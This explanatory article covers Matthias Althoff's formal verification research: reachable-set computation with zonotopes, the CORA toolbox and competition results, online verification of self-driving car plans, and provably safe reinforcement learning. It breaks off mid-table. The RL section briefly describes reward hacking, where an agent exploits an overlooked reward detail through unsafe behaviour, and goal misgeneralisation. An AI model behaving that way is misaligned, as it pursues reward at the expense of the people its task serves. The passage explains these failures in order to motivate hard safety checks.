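# Matthias Althoff on formal verification and provably safe reinforcement learning

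## How reachable sets are computed and when they hold for a real machine

Matthias Althoff is a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case its model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone ran. He applies it to cyber-physical systems, machines whose computations act on the physical world, such as self-driving cars, robots and power grids. More and more of these machines contain learned parts. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts its numerical weights to fit data. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it try actions and rewarding good outcomes. Neither guarantees what the trained system will do, and in much of his work Althoff tries to provide such a guarantee.

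Althoff studied mechatronics and information technology at TUM and completed his doctorate there in 2010 under Martin Buss with the thesis *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*. According to the TUM profile *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff*, he then spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University, led a group on automation systems at Ilmenau University of Technology, and returned to TUM in 2013 as professor of cyber-physical systems.

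Reachability analysis, the method named in the title of Althoff's thesis, has remained central to his research. A system's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, for every allowed starting state, input and disturbance. In *Looking into the Future*, an article in TUM's magazine Faszination Forschung, Althoff said of traffic, "we look at everything that other road users could do". If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, nothing the model allows can lead to an accident.

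Reachable sets usually cannot be computed exactly. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, a review by Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), explains that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it does contain some, the system may be dangerous, or the over-approximation may just be too large. A car that checks each plan before carrying it out brakes unnecessarily in the second case.

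### One step at a time

In a linear system the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus a disturbance: x_{k+1} = A x_k + w_k. The disturbance w_k can take any value in a bounded disturbance set W, which has to cover modelling errors, noise and outside influences all at once. Suppose R_k contains every state the system can be in at step k. Multiply each of those states by A, then add every possible disturbance to every result:

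R_{k+1} = A R_k ⊕ W.

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds each element of one set to each element of the other. The computer repeats this step up to the chosen time horizon and checks whether each set overlaps the unsafe states.

Suppose a cart's controller halves its distance from a centre line at every step, while bumps push it by up to 0.1 m either way. The cart starts between 0.8 and 1.2 m to the right of the line. After one step it is between 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 m and 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 m. After two steps the interval is 0.05 to 0.45 m, and it then approaches −0.2 to 0.2 m without ever extending below −0.2 m. The cart therefore cannot reach a wall 0.25 m to the left of the line, even if every bump pushes it left by the full 0.1 m. This proof applies to a real cart only if no bump pushes it by more than 0.1 m. If bumps can reach 0.15 m, the same arithmetic shows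 that the cart could hit the wall at the fifth step.

A real cart also moves between steps, so for continuous time Althoff and colleagues describe a scheme that cuts the horizon into short intervals of length τ. To cover the whole first interval, the algorithm takes the convex hull (the smallest convex set) around the starting states and the states they reach after time τ, then enlarges it by a margin for what happens in between. It computes each later set by applying the matrix e^{Aτ}, which carries a state forward by τ, to the previous set and adding τW and a small ball whose radius shrinks with τ². The union of all these sets contains the true reachable set, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to τ.

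### Zonotopes

The recurrence applies a matrix map and a Minkowski sum hundreds or thousands of times, so the choice of shapes for storing the sets matters a great deal.

Upright boxes, the obvious choice for enclosing reachable sets, can quickly become much too large because the error from each enclosure carries over into the next. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, if a square with sides of length 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2 ≈ 1.41. If that box is turned by 45 degrees and enclosed in another upright box, the width becomes 2. After eight turns, the real square is back where it started and has not grown, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

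A zonotope avoids it here. It is the set {c + Gβ : β ∈ [−1,1]^q}, where c is the centre and the q columns of the matrix G are the generators. Each point is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Multiplying the zonotope by a matrix M gives a zonotope with centre Mc and generators MG. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes has the sum of their centres as its centre and the generators of both as its generators. Both operations are exact. In the example, the square has the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), each turn rotates these two vectors, and eight turns bring them back to exactly where they started. Zonotopes are also compact to store, since a cube in 20 dimensions has over a million corners but needs only 20 generators.

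However, each Minkowski sum lengthens the list of generators. If W has five generators, a thousand steps add five thousand, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one shortens the list but brings back the wrapping effect. For linear systems that do not change over time, Althoff and colleagues present an algorithm that avoids this trade-off. It keeps the part of the set that comes from the starting states apart from the part that comes from disturbances. The algorithm applies the matrix only to sets with a fixed number of generators and adds up the disturbance contributions separately. It produces the same set, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

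Zonotopes also make the safety test cheap. Suppose the safe states are those with Cx ≤ d, where each row of C and entry of d describes one flat boundary. The zonotope lies entirely inside exactly when

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ d,

where |CG| takes absolute values entry by entry and 1 is a column of ones, so that |CG|1 adds up each row. The reason is simple. To get as far as possible towards one boundary, set each β to +1 or −1, whichever points that way, and each generator then contributes the absolute value of its component in that direction.

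For instance, suppose a zonotope has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.25), and the limits are x₁ ≤ 2.2 and x₂ ≤ 1. The largest value of x₁ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the largest value of x₂ is 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the zonotope satisfies both limits. Adding a disturbance with the single generator (0.3, 0) raises the largest value of x₁ to 2.3, which exceeds 2.2, so the test fails. Setting every β to +1 gives a state that violates the limit, (2.3, 0.25). Whether the real system can reach that state depends on how much the zonotope over-approximates the reachable set.

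### Nonlinear systems

Most machines are nonlinear. A car's sideways motion, for example, depends on the sine of its heading, so no fixed matrix can map its current state to its next one. The usual remedy is to approximate the true dynamics near a chosen point with a linear model and bound the error. The bound comes from the remainder term of Taylor's theorem. The computer evaluates this term over a whole region with interval arithmetic, which uses ranges instead of single numbers. The algorithm then treats the remainder as one more disturbance and adds it to the reachable set, so the result contains every true trajectory even if the approximation is crude.

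The error of a linear approximation depends heavily on the size of the set. If the line 2x − 1 approximates x² near x = 1, the error is (x − 1)². This is at most 0.01 for x between 0.9 and 1.1, but up to 0.25 for x between 0.5 and 1.5, so a range five times as wide has a maximum error 25 times as large. A large error enlarges the next set, which in turn increases the next error, and unless the dynamics pull trajectories together, the computed sets can grow without bound. Splitting the starting set into pieces and treating each separately reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

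Nonlinear dynamics also bend sets, and a zonotope cannot represent a bent set exactly because zonotopes are always convex. For example, the arc of points (α, α²) for α between −1 and 1 has its ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Every convex shape that covers the arc must also contain the midpoint between those ends, (0, 1), although no point of the arc comes within 0.86 of it. An obstacle at (0, 1) would therefore trigger a false alarm with any convex shape.

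Polynomial zonotopes, which Althoff introduced in 2013, solve this by allowing powers and products of the factors. The set consists of all points c + Σᵢ (Πₖ αₖ^{E(k,i)}) gᵢ with every αₖ between −1 and 1, where E(k,i) is the whole-number exponent of factor αₖ in the term for generator gᵢ. With one factor, generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and exponents 1 and 2, the formula gives the arc exactly. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced this more compact form.

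The comparison below, which follows Althoff and colleagues, shows how the computation for a single operation grows with the number of dimensions n, assuming about n generators. "Not exact" means the result no longer has the same shape, so the computer has to enclose it in a set that does, which loses accuracy.

| Shape | Matrix map | Minkowski sum | Quadratic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright box | not exact | n | not exact |
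| Ellipsoid | n³ | not exact | not exact |
| Polytope (list of flat boundaries) | n³, invertible matrices only | 2ⁿ | not exact |
| Zonotope | n³ | n | not exact |
| Polynomial zonotope | n³ | n | n⁴ |

For linear systems, few set representations work better than zonotopes. Polynomial zonotopes are more accurate on nonlinear dynamics but need more computation, as the last column shows. Both scale better than the older approach of solving a partial differential equation on a grid, which needs 10¹² cells for six dimensions with 100 grid points per axis. Zonotopes work up to roughly 1,000 state variables, according to the review. Beyond that, one has to break the system into parts or use Krylov methods, which work in a much smaller subspace and never form the full matrix exponential.

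### CORA and the ARCH competition

Althoff began writing CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, in September 2006, a few months into his doctorate. It is now a MATLAB toolbox with several developers, and it requires a few other toolboxes, including the optimization package YALMIP. A user describes a system, its set of starting states and its set of possible disturbances. CORA then computes over-approximations of the reachable sets and checks them against a specification. It handles linear, nonlinear and hybrid systems, which switch between different dynamics as a gearbox does.

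CORA has recently expanded towards learning and data. TUM's *CORA v2025* (2024) lists inner approximations for nonlinear systems, which are sets guaranteed to lie inside the true reachable set. It also lists better verification of neural networks, where zonotopes can also be passed through the layers. TUM's *CORA v2026* (2025) adds automatic identification of a model from measurements and a certificate for containment checks. Previously, a result of "false" could mean either that one set was not inside the other or that CORA could not determine whether it was.

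In the *Manual v2026*, Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that the toolbox's results depend heavily on the chosen parameters, and that a poor choice can give a uselessly large set where a good one would have worked. They also warn that numerical results may vary with the MATLAB version. A user can loosen the containment check by a small tolerance to offset rounding errors, but then a point slightly outside the set may count as inside. Ariadne, a rival tool, controls the rounding in every operation.

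The best evidence on how well reachability analysis scales comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which verification tools attempt shared benchmark problems but are not ranked. In the linear category, the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) compares CORA with one other tool, JuliaReach. One benchmark, a model of heat spreading through a block, comes in five sizes. CORA verified the version with 8,000 variables in 22 seconds and the one with 125,000 in about 20 minutes. Neither tool verified the version with a million variables. These figures slightly overstate how well the method scales, because the heat model has no disturbance and only its starting temperature is uncertain.

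The results on randomly generated systems are more informative. These systems have uncertain inputs, and the organisers create them on the evaluation server so that nobody can tune a tool to them beforehand. CORA solved the largest, with 5,000 variables, in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach solved none with 500 or more. JuliaReach was faster on other problems. For a vehicle powertrain with 51 variables, it took about a hundredth of a second, while CORA took 227 seconds.

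In these results, greater accuracy takes more computing time. One benchmark models three vehicles that follow each other and may lose radio contact at any moment. CORA proved the looser of two distance limits in 8 seconds, using up to 400 generators per dimension. Proving the tighter limit took 25 seconds, with twice as many generators and time steps less than half as long. When contact could be lost only in certain time windows, CORA also proved the looser limit for all time. It enlarged the reachable set slightly at one moment and checked that the system later returned inside the enlarged set, so no new states could be reached after that.

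Nonlinear problems remain much harder, and problem sizes drop from thousands of variables to a handful. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six tools. On a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, CORA took 9 seconds when each starting value was uncertain by ±0.01. At ±0.1 the linear approximation no longer sufficed, and the polynomial method took 248 seconds. JuliaReach needed about one second in both cases, but only CORA could verify that a small power grid returns to its normal range after a brief fault, which took 299 seconds. Verifying nonlinear systems still requires expert work. For two coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and insert two artificial boundaries by hand to keep the reachable sets from growing out of control. The table lists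 a time of 571 seconds for CORA on this problem, though the text includes it among the tools that did not finish in reasonable time.

### From the model to the machine

Everything so far concerns a model. The proof shows that no cart with bumps of at most 0.1 m hits the wall. Set arithmetic can't show whether the cart in the laboratory fits that description, so this has to be tested empirically.

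Conformance links the model to the real machine. It requires every state of the machine to lie inside the model's reachable set at the corresponding time, so if those sets are safe, the machine is too. The model can be inaccurate as long as its reachable sets are large enough to meet this requirement.

Engineers check conformance against recordings. For the cart, they can calculate the bump by subtracting half of one position from the next. On most machines, sensors do not measure the full state, so engineers compute which sensor readings the model allows at each moment, given the same inputs, and look for a recorded reading outside that set. Althoff and colleagues call this reachset conformance checking, and they cite a test that Roehm, Oehlerking, Woehrle and Althoff published in 2016. Their definition covers only recorded behaviours, so passing the check does not prove that the model includes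 everything the machine can do.

A single recorded bump of 0.12 m proves that the model's bound of 0.1 m is wrong. The engineer can then enlarge the disturbance set until it covers all the data, which is roughly what CORA's new function for establishing conformance automates. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) combines the identification of such a model with the design of the controller. This is sensible because a larger disturbance set is more likely to cover the real machine's behavior but makes safety harder to prove. At 0.15 m, the cart's safety proof fails, and the engineer has to improve the controller or move the wall.

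A recording with no violations proves much less. Suppose the cart has made 10,000 steps and no bump exceeded 0.1 m. Bumps might still occasionally reach 0.15 m and not have done so yet. W must cover all future bumps, and no finite list of past ones can guarantee that it does. If the bumps are independent and the conditions stay the same, the recording supports a weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 bumps will exceed the bound. For a machine that takes 100 steps a second, this still allows a violation about every half minute. Conditions also change, for example when the tyres wear or someone puts a heavier load on the cart.

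So the disturbance set depends on both data and engineering judgement (physical limits, safety margins, knowledge of how the data came about). Any safety argument about a physical machine needs some assumption of this kind, and here it is stated in one place, as a set that people can inspect and try to falsify. The approach can also improve performance. The review describes an office robot, developed with conformance checking, that was provably safe and in simulation reached its goal 1.4 to 3.5 times faster than navigation under the relevant ISO standards.

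In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, Alanwar, Koch, Allgöwer and colleagues (2021) compute reachable sets directly from data for systems with unknown matrices. Given a bound on the noise, they find all the matrices that fit the measurements and propagate the starting set through every one of them. They represent these matrices with a matrix zonotope, whose centre and generators are matrices rather than vectors.

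In the cart example, the matrix is a single number. Suppose we don't know that the controller halves the distance, and the recording shows a move from 1 m to 0.55 m. If bumps are at most 0.1 m, the unknown factor lies between 0.45 and 0.65. A second move, from 2 m to 0.98 m, puts it between 0.44 and 0.54. Together, the two moves narrow the factor to between 0.45 and 0.54, so a cart that starts between 0.8 and 1.2 m will next be between 0.26 and 0.75 m. This range is only a little wider than the 0.3 to 0.7 m we would get if we knew the factor.

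The calculation still depends on the bound on the bumps, which now also determines which factors remain possible. If a bump of 0.15 m had occurred during the first move, the cart would have stopped at 0.65 m, and the calculation would have put the factor between 0.55 and 0.75, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The second move would have revealed the mistake, because no factor fits both ranges. With the first move alone, the calculation would have returned a reachable set based on the wrong factors, with no sign of an error.

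## Checking a self-driving car's plan before it is carried out

Unlike the cart, which only had to cope with bumps, a car in traffic also has to cope with other people, and no set of test drives covers everything they might do. In Faszination Forschung, Althoff estimated that an autonomous car would have to drive about 440 million kilometres to show, with 95% certainty, that it is as reliable as a human driver. By the same arithmetic as for the cart's bumps, driving that distance without a certain kind of accident would show that it happens less than once in about 147 million kilometres. Strictly speaking, every change to the software restarts the count. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that even if traffic situations were sorted into types, there would still be too many to verify.

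Althoff's answer is online verification, in which the car checks each plan just before carrying it out. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version with test drives at Carnegie Mellon. Althoff later developed the idea in justITSELF, a European Research Council project whose last reporting period ended in June 2024. According to the project summary, CORDIS's *Just-in-time Self-Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the problem becomes easier because the car can measure the current situation to within its sensor errors, has only a few plans to check, and has to look only a short time ahead.

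### One planning cycle

Each cycle starts with an intended trajectory, which can come from any planner, including a neural network. Planners usually aim for a comfortable ride and assume that other road users will do what is most likely. A separate program, the safety layer, then checks the trajectory against everything else those road users could lawfully do.

The word "lawfully" is there because absolute safety is impossible. Someone can always drive into the back of a stationary car. The safety layer is therefore designed for legal safety, meaning the car causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules.

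*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes SPOT, a tool that computes the area each road user could occupy over the next few seconds. SPOT uses several simple motion models, each of which allows more than traffic rules and physics do, and keeps only the positions that all of them allow. Each model's reachable set contains every lawful movement, so their overlap does too.

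By default, SPOT assumes that pedestrians accelerate by at most 1 m/s² and walk no faster than 2 m/s. If a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s, the acceleration limit alone would allow her to be anywhere from her present position to 9 m ahead after three seconds. The model with the speed limit gives a range from 4.4 m behind her present position to 5.9 m ahead. The positions that both models allow extend from 0 to 5.9 m ahead and up to 4.4 m to either side. Traffic rules may then exclude part of the road.

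SPOT also accounts for road users the car cannot see. Wherever a lane or footpath crosses the edge of the car's field of view, it adds a phantom road user if one there could affect the car. If the phantom is moving, SPOT considers every speed the traffic rules permit.

These predicted areas grow quickly, so the intended trajectory often crosses one. Rejecting every such plan would leave the car stuck. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff instead keep the first part of the plan, up to the last moment at which the car can still certainly avoid a collision. From there they add a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.

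If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, the safe distance is

d = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ,

where v is the car's speed, a its maximum braking and δ its reaction time, while v_b and a_b are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. Pek and Althoff's test car had a braking limit of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s. At 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 + 3 = 15.5 m to stop before a stationary obstacle. Behind a vehicle that also drives at 10 m/s and brakes equally hard, 3 m is enough. If that vehicle can brake twice as hard, the car needs 9.25 m.

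The planner for these emergency manoeuvres has to be fast. It first works out the motion along the road and then the motion across it. Simplified equations make each step a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. The planner swerves only if braking is not enough. With several obstacles, it is difficult to choose which side to pass each one on. To make this choice, Pek uses the drivable area in his dissertation under Althoff, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020). The drivable area is the set of all positions the car can reach without touching a predicted area. Gaps between obstacles form separate corridors within it, and the planner searches each corridor for a trajectory.

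The prediction covers only a few seconds, but a proof by induction shows that the guarantee has no time limit. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place and stays there until the safety layer verifies a plan. It then drives off, and the layer tries to verify the next plan before the car reaches the point where the current plan's fail-safe trajectory begins. The car switches to the new plan if this succeeds. Otherwise it continues on the old one, including the fail-safe trajectory, which the layer has already checked against everything other road users may lawfully do. Either way, the car begins the next cycle with a verified plan, so the same argument applies again.

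If verification fails, whether because the planner proposed an unsafe plan or because the solver ran out of time, the car still has its previous plan. If it has begun an emergency manoeuvre, it can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes, without completing the manoeuvre.

### Traffic rules as formulas

A computer can use a traffic rule only if the rule is precise. Althoff's group writes rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the past" to ordinary logic. With G for "always", SPOT's speed rule for other vehicles becomes

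G(|v| ≤ 1.2 · v_limit).

The factor of 1.2 allows for slight speeding, so on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, SPOT's predictions include speeds of up to 60 km/h.

Other rules depend on what has just happened. A driver must keep a safe distance, but if another car has just cut in, the driver needs some time to restore the gap. With three seconds for this, one could write

G(behind(a, b) ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in(b, a) → distance(a, b) ≥ d),

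where O[0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds". In words, whenever a is behind b and b has not cut in during the last three seconds, a keeps at least the distance d.

Expressing a traffic rule in logic is easier than deciding what counts as cutting in or how long the grace period should be, details that statutes rarely specify. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine earlier works that formalise traffic rules, only two of which draw on court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

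### Recorded Munich traffic

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the safety layer on critical city scenes they had recorded in real traffic. The simulated car carried out only verified trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users.

Pek's dissertation describes three scenes from the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at his phone. In the left turn, the safety layer could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car while a cyclist was passing, so it prepared to stop at the intersection. Once the cyclist had gone, it verified the turn and let the car turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

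Pek ran the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. With this planner, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² before the intersection but waited there for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, it switched back and forth between the intended and fail-safe trajectories and averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s with a normal planner. So the layer can keep the car safe in these scenes even with a very bad planner, though the ride would probably be uncomfortable.

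The scenes are part of CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning benchmarks that Althoff's group started. Each scenario has an identifier, a road map and the other road users' movements, so different groups can test their planners on the same problem. Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments, so the group also generates critical scenarios automatically. An optimiser changes the other vehicles' positions and speeds until the car's drivable area becomes very small.

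### Test track and commuter route

Pek and Althoff put the safety layer into a BMW 7 Series and made 127 test drives on a fenced track near Munich in August 2018. They used foam dummies as obstacles and simulated all other moving vehicles and all pedestrian movement in the car's computer.

In some drives, a deliberately bad planner chose speeds and swerved at random. In one of these, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and after seven seconds the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in every drive, and verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the examples the study describes.

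However, the car did not follow its trajectories exactly. Pek reports a position error of up to 2.25 m, and the proof covers such errors only if the safety margin is large enough. Conformance checking could determine that margin. In a first attempt, a student of Pek's estimated the disturbances from the test drives and used CORA to compute reachable sets for 16,000 short pieces of trajectory. With these sets, one emergency stop remained collision-free, but one swerve could have taken the car off the road.

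Pek and Althoff tested how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic by running its checks on recordings of a human driving the BMW four times along a 17 km commuter route on an afternoon in March 2019. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) passed. The other 101 correspond to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive. They looked at each one and judged 47 justified and 54 false alarms.

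| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver found no trajectory although the situation was safe | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

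The 18 cases of high uncertainty could be classified either way, because the layer was right to be careful but the traffic may have been harmless. Counting them as false alarms raises the share of false alarms from 53% to 71%. Most of the other 54 false alarms look fixable, since better rules and a more reliable solver would remove 47 of them. The longest false alarm would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s over 1.75 seconds, which a passenger might well notice.

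The main weakness of this figure is that it describes a human driver. No planner was available, so the researchers assumed that the driver's current steering and acceleration would stay constant for six seconds. A planner that brakes later or leaves smaller gaps could trigger many more interventions, and a more careful one could trigger fewer. The layer also never controlled the car on this route, so nobody saw how surrounding traffic would have reacted to its braking.

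### What the critics said

When the Nature Machine Intelligence paper came out, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* collected comments from five British academics. Four of them objected to the assumption that other people obey the rules. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist, said it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family that the autonomous car had not caused the crash if a different system could have avoided it. Pek acknowledged this limit, telling Inverse, "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety."

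SPOT adjusts its predictions when someone breaks a rule. If it measures a car at 70 km/h where the limit is 50, it raises the top speed it assumes for that car from 1.2 to 1.5 times the limit, which is 75 km/h. But Pek acknowledges that by the time SPOT reacts, the self-driving car's current fail-safe trajectory may no longer be safe. In the scene with the phone, the researchers had lifted the ban on crossing before the man stepped into the road. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make this decision. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, doubted that a car's sensors can tell whether someone is looking at a phone.

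The assumed limits do not always hold in practice either. On the commuter route, Koschi and Althoff had to raise the acceleration limit for 6.9% of the pedestrians they counted and the speed limit for 5.8%. They attribute most violations of their assumptions to measurement errors and gaps in the map data, though some road users did break the rules. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. That seems right to me, but the planner above the safety layer can still drive more defensively than the law requires.

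Chrisley also objected that the car itself is allowed to choose only legal manoeuvres, even when a harmless infraction would prevent a crash. In a mild example from the commuter drive, the pedestrian stepped into the lane and the safety layer found no new trajectory that would stop the car in its own lane. The human driver went around, partly in the oncoming lane.

Benjamin Heydecker, who studies transport, expected low speeds and stop-go driving. John McDermid, a safety engineer, pointed to a plot in which the car spent more than half its time on a fail-safe trajectory. The low intervention rate on the commuter route only partly addresses these concerns, because it was measured on a human's driving. Pek also had 31 people try adaptive cruise control with and without the safety layer in a driving simulator. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five scenarios and significantly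 more comfortable in three. But the version with the layer received information about vehicles cutting in, while the ordinary version ignored them, which may explain much of the difference.

Sharkey complained that the work was "all conducted in computer simulation". This is fair for the paper he was reviewing, but the 127 test drives partly address it because they used a real car, though not real moving traffic. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, objected that equations are not programs and that a stationary car is not always safe, for example on a motorway. The method restricts where the car may stop, and in the left turn it did not let the car stop inside the intersection. Pek largely agrees with Thimbleby about the software. He writes that his prototype could behave unsafely because nobody has verified its code, and he proposes verifying it with formal tools such as Isabelle.

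McDermid's point about sensors is the hardest to answer. If the planner and the safety layer use the same sensors, one sensor error can make both wrong. SPOT's phantoms account for people outside the field of view, but Koschi and Althoff define that field as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone. The proof therefore doesn't cover a cyclist inside the field of view whom the sensors miss.

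The error bounds may be too small even for people the car does detect. Pek converts the standard deviations from the car's tracking filter into intervals. If an interval extends one standard deviation to each side and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside it about a third of the time. Wider intervals would make this rarer but lead to more interventions.

### EDGAR

In 2020, Pek said the next step was to drive in city traffic with the safety layer in control. Two years later, Faszination Forschung reported that road tests were under way. Althoff's group now uses EDGAR, an autonomous research vehicle with lidar, radar and ultrasound sensors. Althoff presents the car in a film that accompanies *Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning. The car generates possible plans and carries out only those it has proved safe.

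Gruber and Althoff also made the method more flexible about computing time, which varies with the number of road users nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, they start with a coarse prediction that is quick to compute and refine it for as long as time allows. If time runs out early, the result is more cautious but still valid. According to CORDIS, the justITSELF team demonstrated its methods on EDGAR and on a real robot, and a construction robotics startup is to commercialise them. The CORDIS summary gives no intervention rate for EDGAR.

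## Keeping a reinforcement learning agent within verified actions

The safety layer in the BMW avoided collisions even when the planner chose speeds at random. A reinforcement learning agent needs the same kind of check because it starts out much like that planner, trying many bad actions to find good ones. Unlike the planner, the agent learns from what happens after the check changes its action, so the way the check corrects actions affects what the agent learns.

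*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, including Althoff, 2022; final version 2023) surveys methods for keeping a reinforcement learning agent within verified actions. It defines provably safe reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees during both training and operation, and it identifies 47 papers out of 620 that offer them.

### Why a reward is not enough

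The survey sorts safe reinforcement learning by the strength of its guarantee. With soft constraints, the designer includes safety in the reward or the optimisation problem, and the agent learns from its violations. This needs no model of the system and works well where failures do little harm. Methods with probabilistic guarantees use a probabilistic model, often learned from data, and occasionally allow an unsafe action. They suit systems whose errors cannot be bounded. Hard guarantees require bounds on these errors, and the agent then carries out only verified actions.

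Most research uses soft constraints, but Krasowski and colleagues give several reasons why a reward can't guarantee safety. A designer may overlook a detail, and the agent may then collect a high reward through unsafe behaviour (reward hacking). Learning the reward from human feedback doesn't solve this, because people find it hard to convey a safety limit that applies only rarely or under certain conditions. Someone who compares clips of driving may never see one in which a child runs into the road. Even with a correct reward, the agent may fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

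The survey also mentions goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to act safely but ignores its task. Hard guarantees do not help with this, since an agent restricted to safe actions can still pursue the wrong goal. Safety terms in the reward may still be useful, but these arguments show that they cannot replace a check.

### The safety function

The check is a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if it has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. It may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

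φ returns 1 only if every state the action could lead to is safe and has at least one action for which φ also returns 1. The second condition is needed because a crash can be unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is one metre from a wall at 50 km/h. If the agent starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions, the system stays safe until the end of the episode (the survey's Proposition 1). This follows by an induction like the one for the car, since each verified action leads, under any disturbance, to a safe state that also has a verified action.

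This definition refers to itself, so a computer needs some way to evaluate it. One way is to find a control invariant set, a set of states for which some action always keeps the system inside. Suppose a cart runs on a domed track and slides away from the centre, so that

x_{k+1} = 1.2 x_k + a_k + w_k,

where x is its distance from the centre in metres, the action a is between −1 and 1, and bumps w are at most 0.1 m either way. There are walls at −0.5 and 0.5. The rule a = −1.2x cancels the slide, so from anywhere between the walls the cart ends up within 0.1 m of the centre. The interval between the walls is therefore control invariant, and the rule can serve as a fail-safe controller. Now φ only has to look one step ahead and check that 1.2x + a stays between −0.4 and 0.4, which leaves room for the bump. At the centre, the safe actions are those from −0.4 to 0.4.

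For more complicated systems, set-based controller synthesis searches for a set and a controller together, such that the system, starting from any state in the set and under any allowed disturbance, is inside the set again after one step. The set should be large because the agent may not leave it. For their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues used an algorithm by Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff that represents these sets by generators. They then used CORA to convert the result into a list of flat boundaries, so that they could test each action with the zonotope inequality. This conversion takes too much computation in high dimensions.

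When obstacles move, φ can instead check a whole plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a safe terminal set, like the car's fail-safe trajectories.

### What to do with an unsafe action

Suppose the cart is at the centre of the domed track and the agent proposes the action 0.9. This would carry the cart past the wall, so φ returns 0.

Action replacement discards the proposal. It either draws a random action from the safe range or uses the fail-safe controller, which gives 0 at the centre. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0.4. Action masking limits the agent's choice beforehand. With a finite list of actions, the program sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous actions, the survey proposes squeezing the full range [a_min, a_max] into the safe range [b_min, b_max]:

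ã = (a − a_min) · (b_max − b_min)/(a_max − a_min) + b_min.

In the example, this gives 1.9 × 0.8/2 − 0.4 = 0.36. The formula also changes proposals that were already safe. The last column of the table shows the results for an untrained agent that proposes every value between −1 and 1 equally often.

| Method | Proposal 0.9 | Proposal 0.3 | Actions of an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random | any value from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.3 | spread evenly over the safe range |
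| Replacement, fail-safe | 0 | 0.3 | exactly 0 in 60% of steps |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.3 | exactly −0.4 or 0.4 in 60% of steps |
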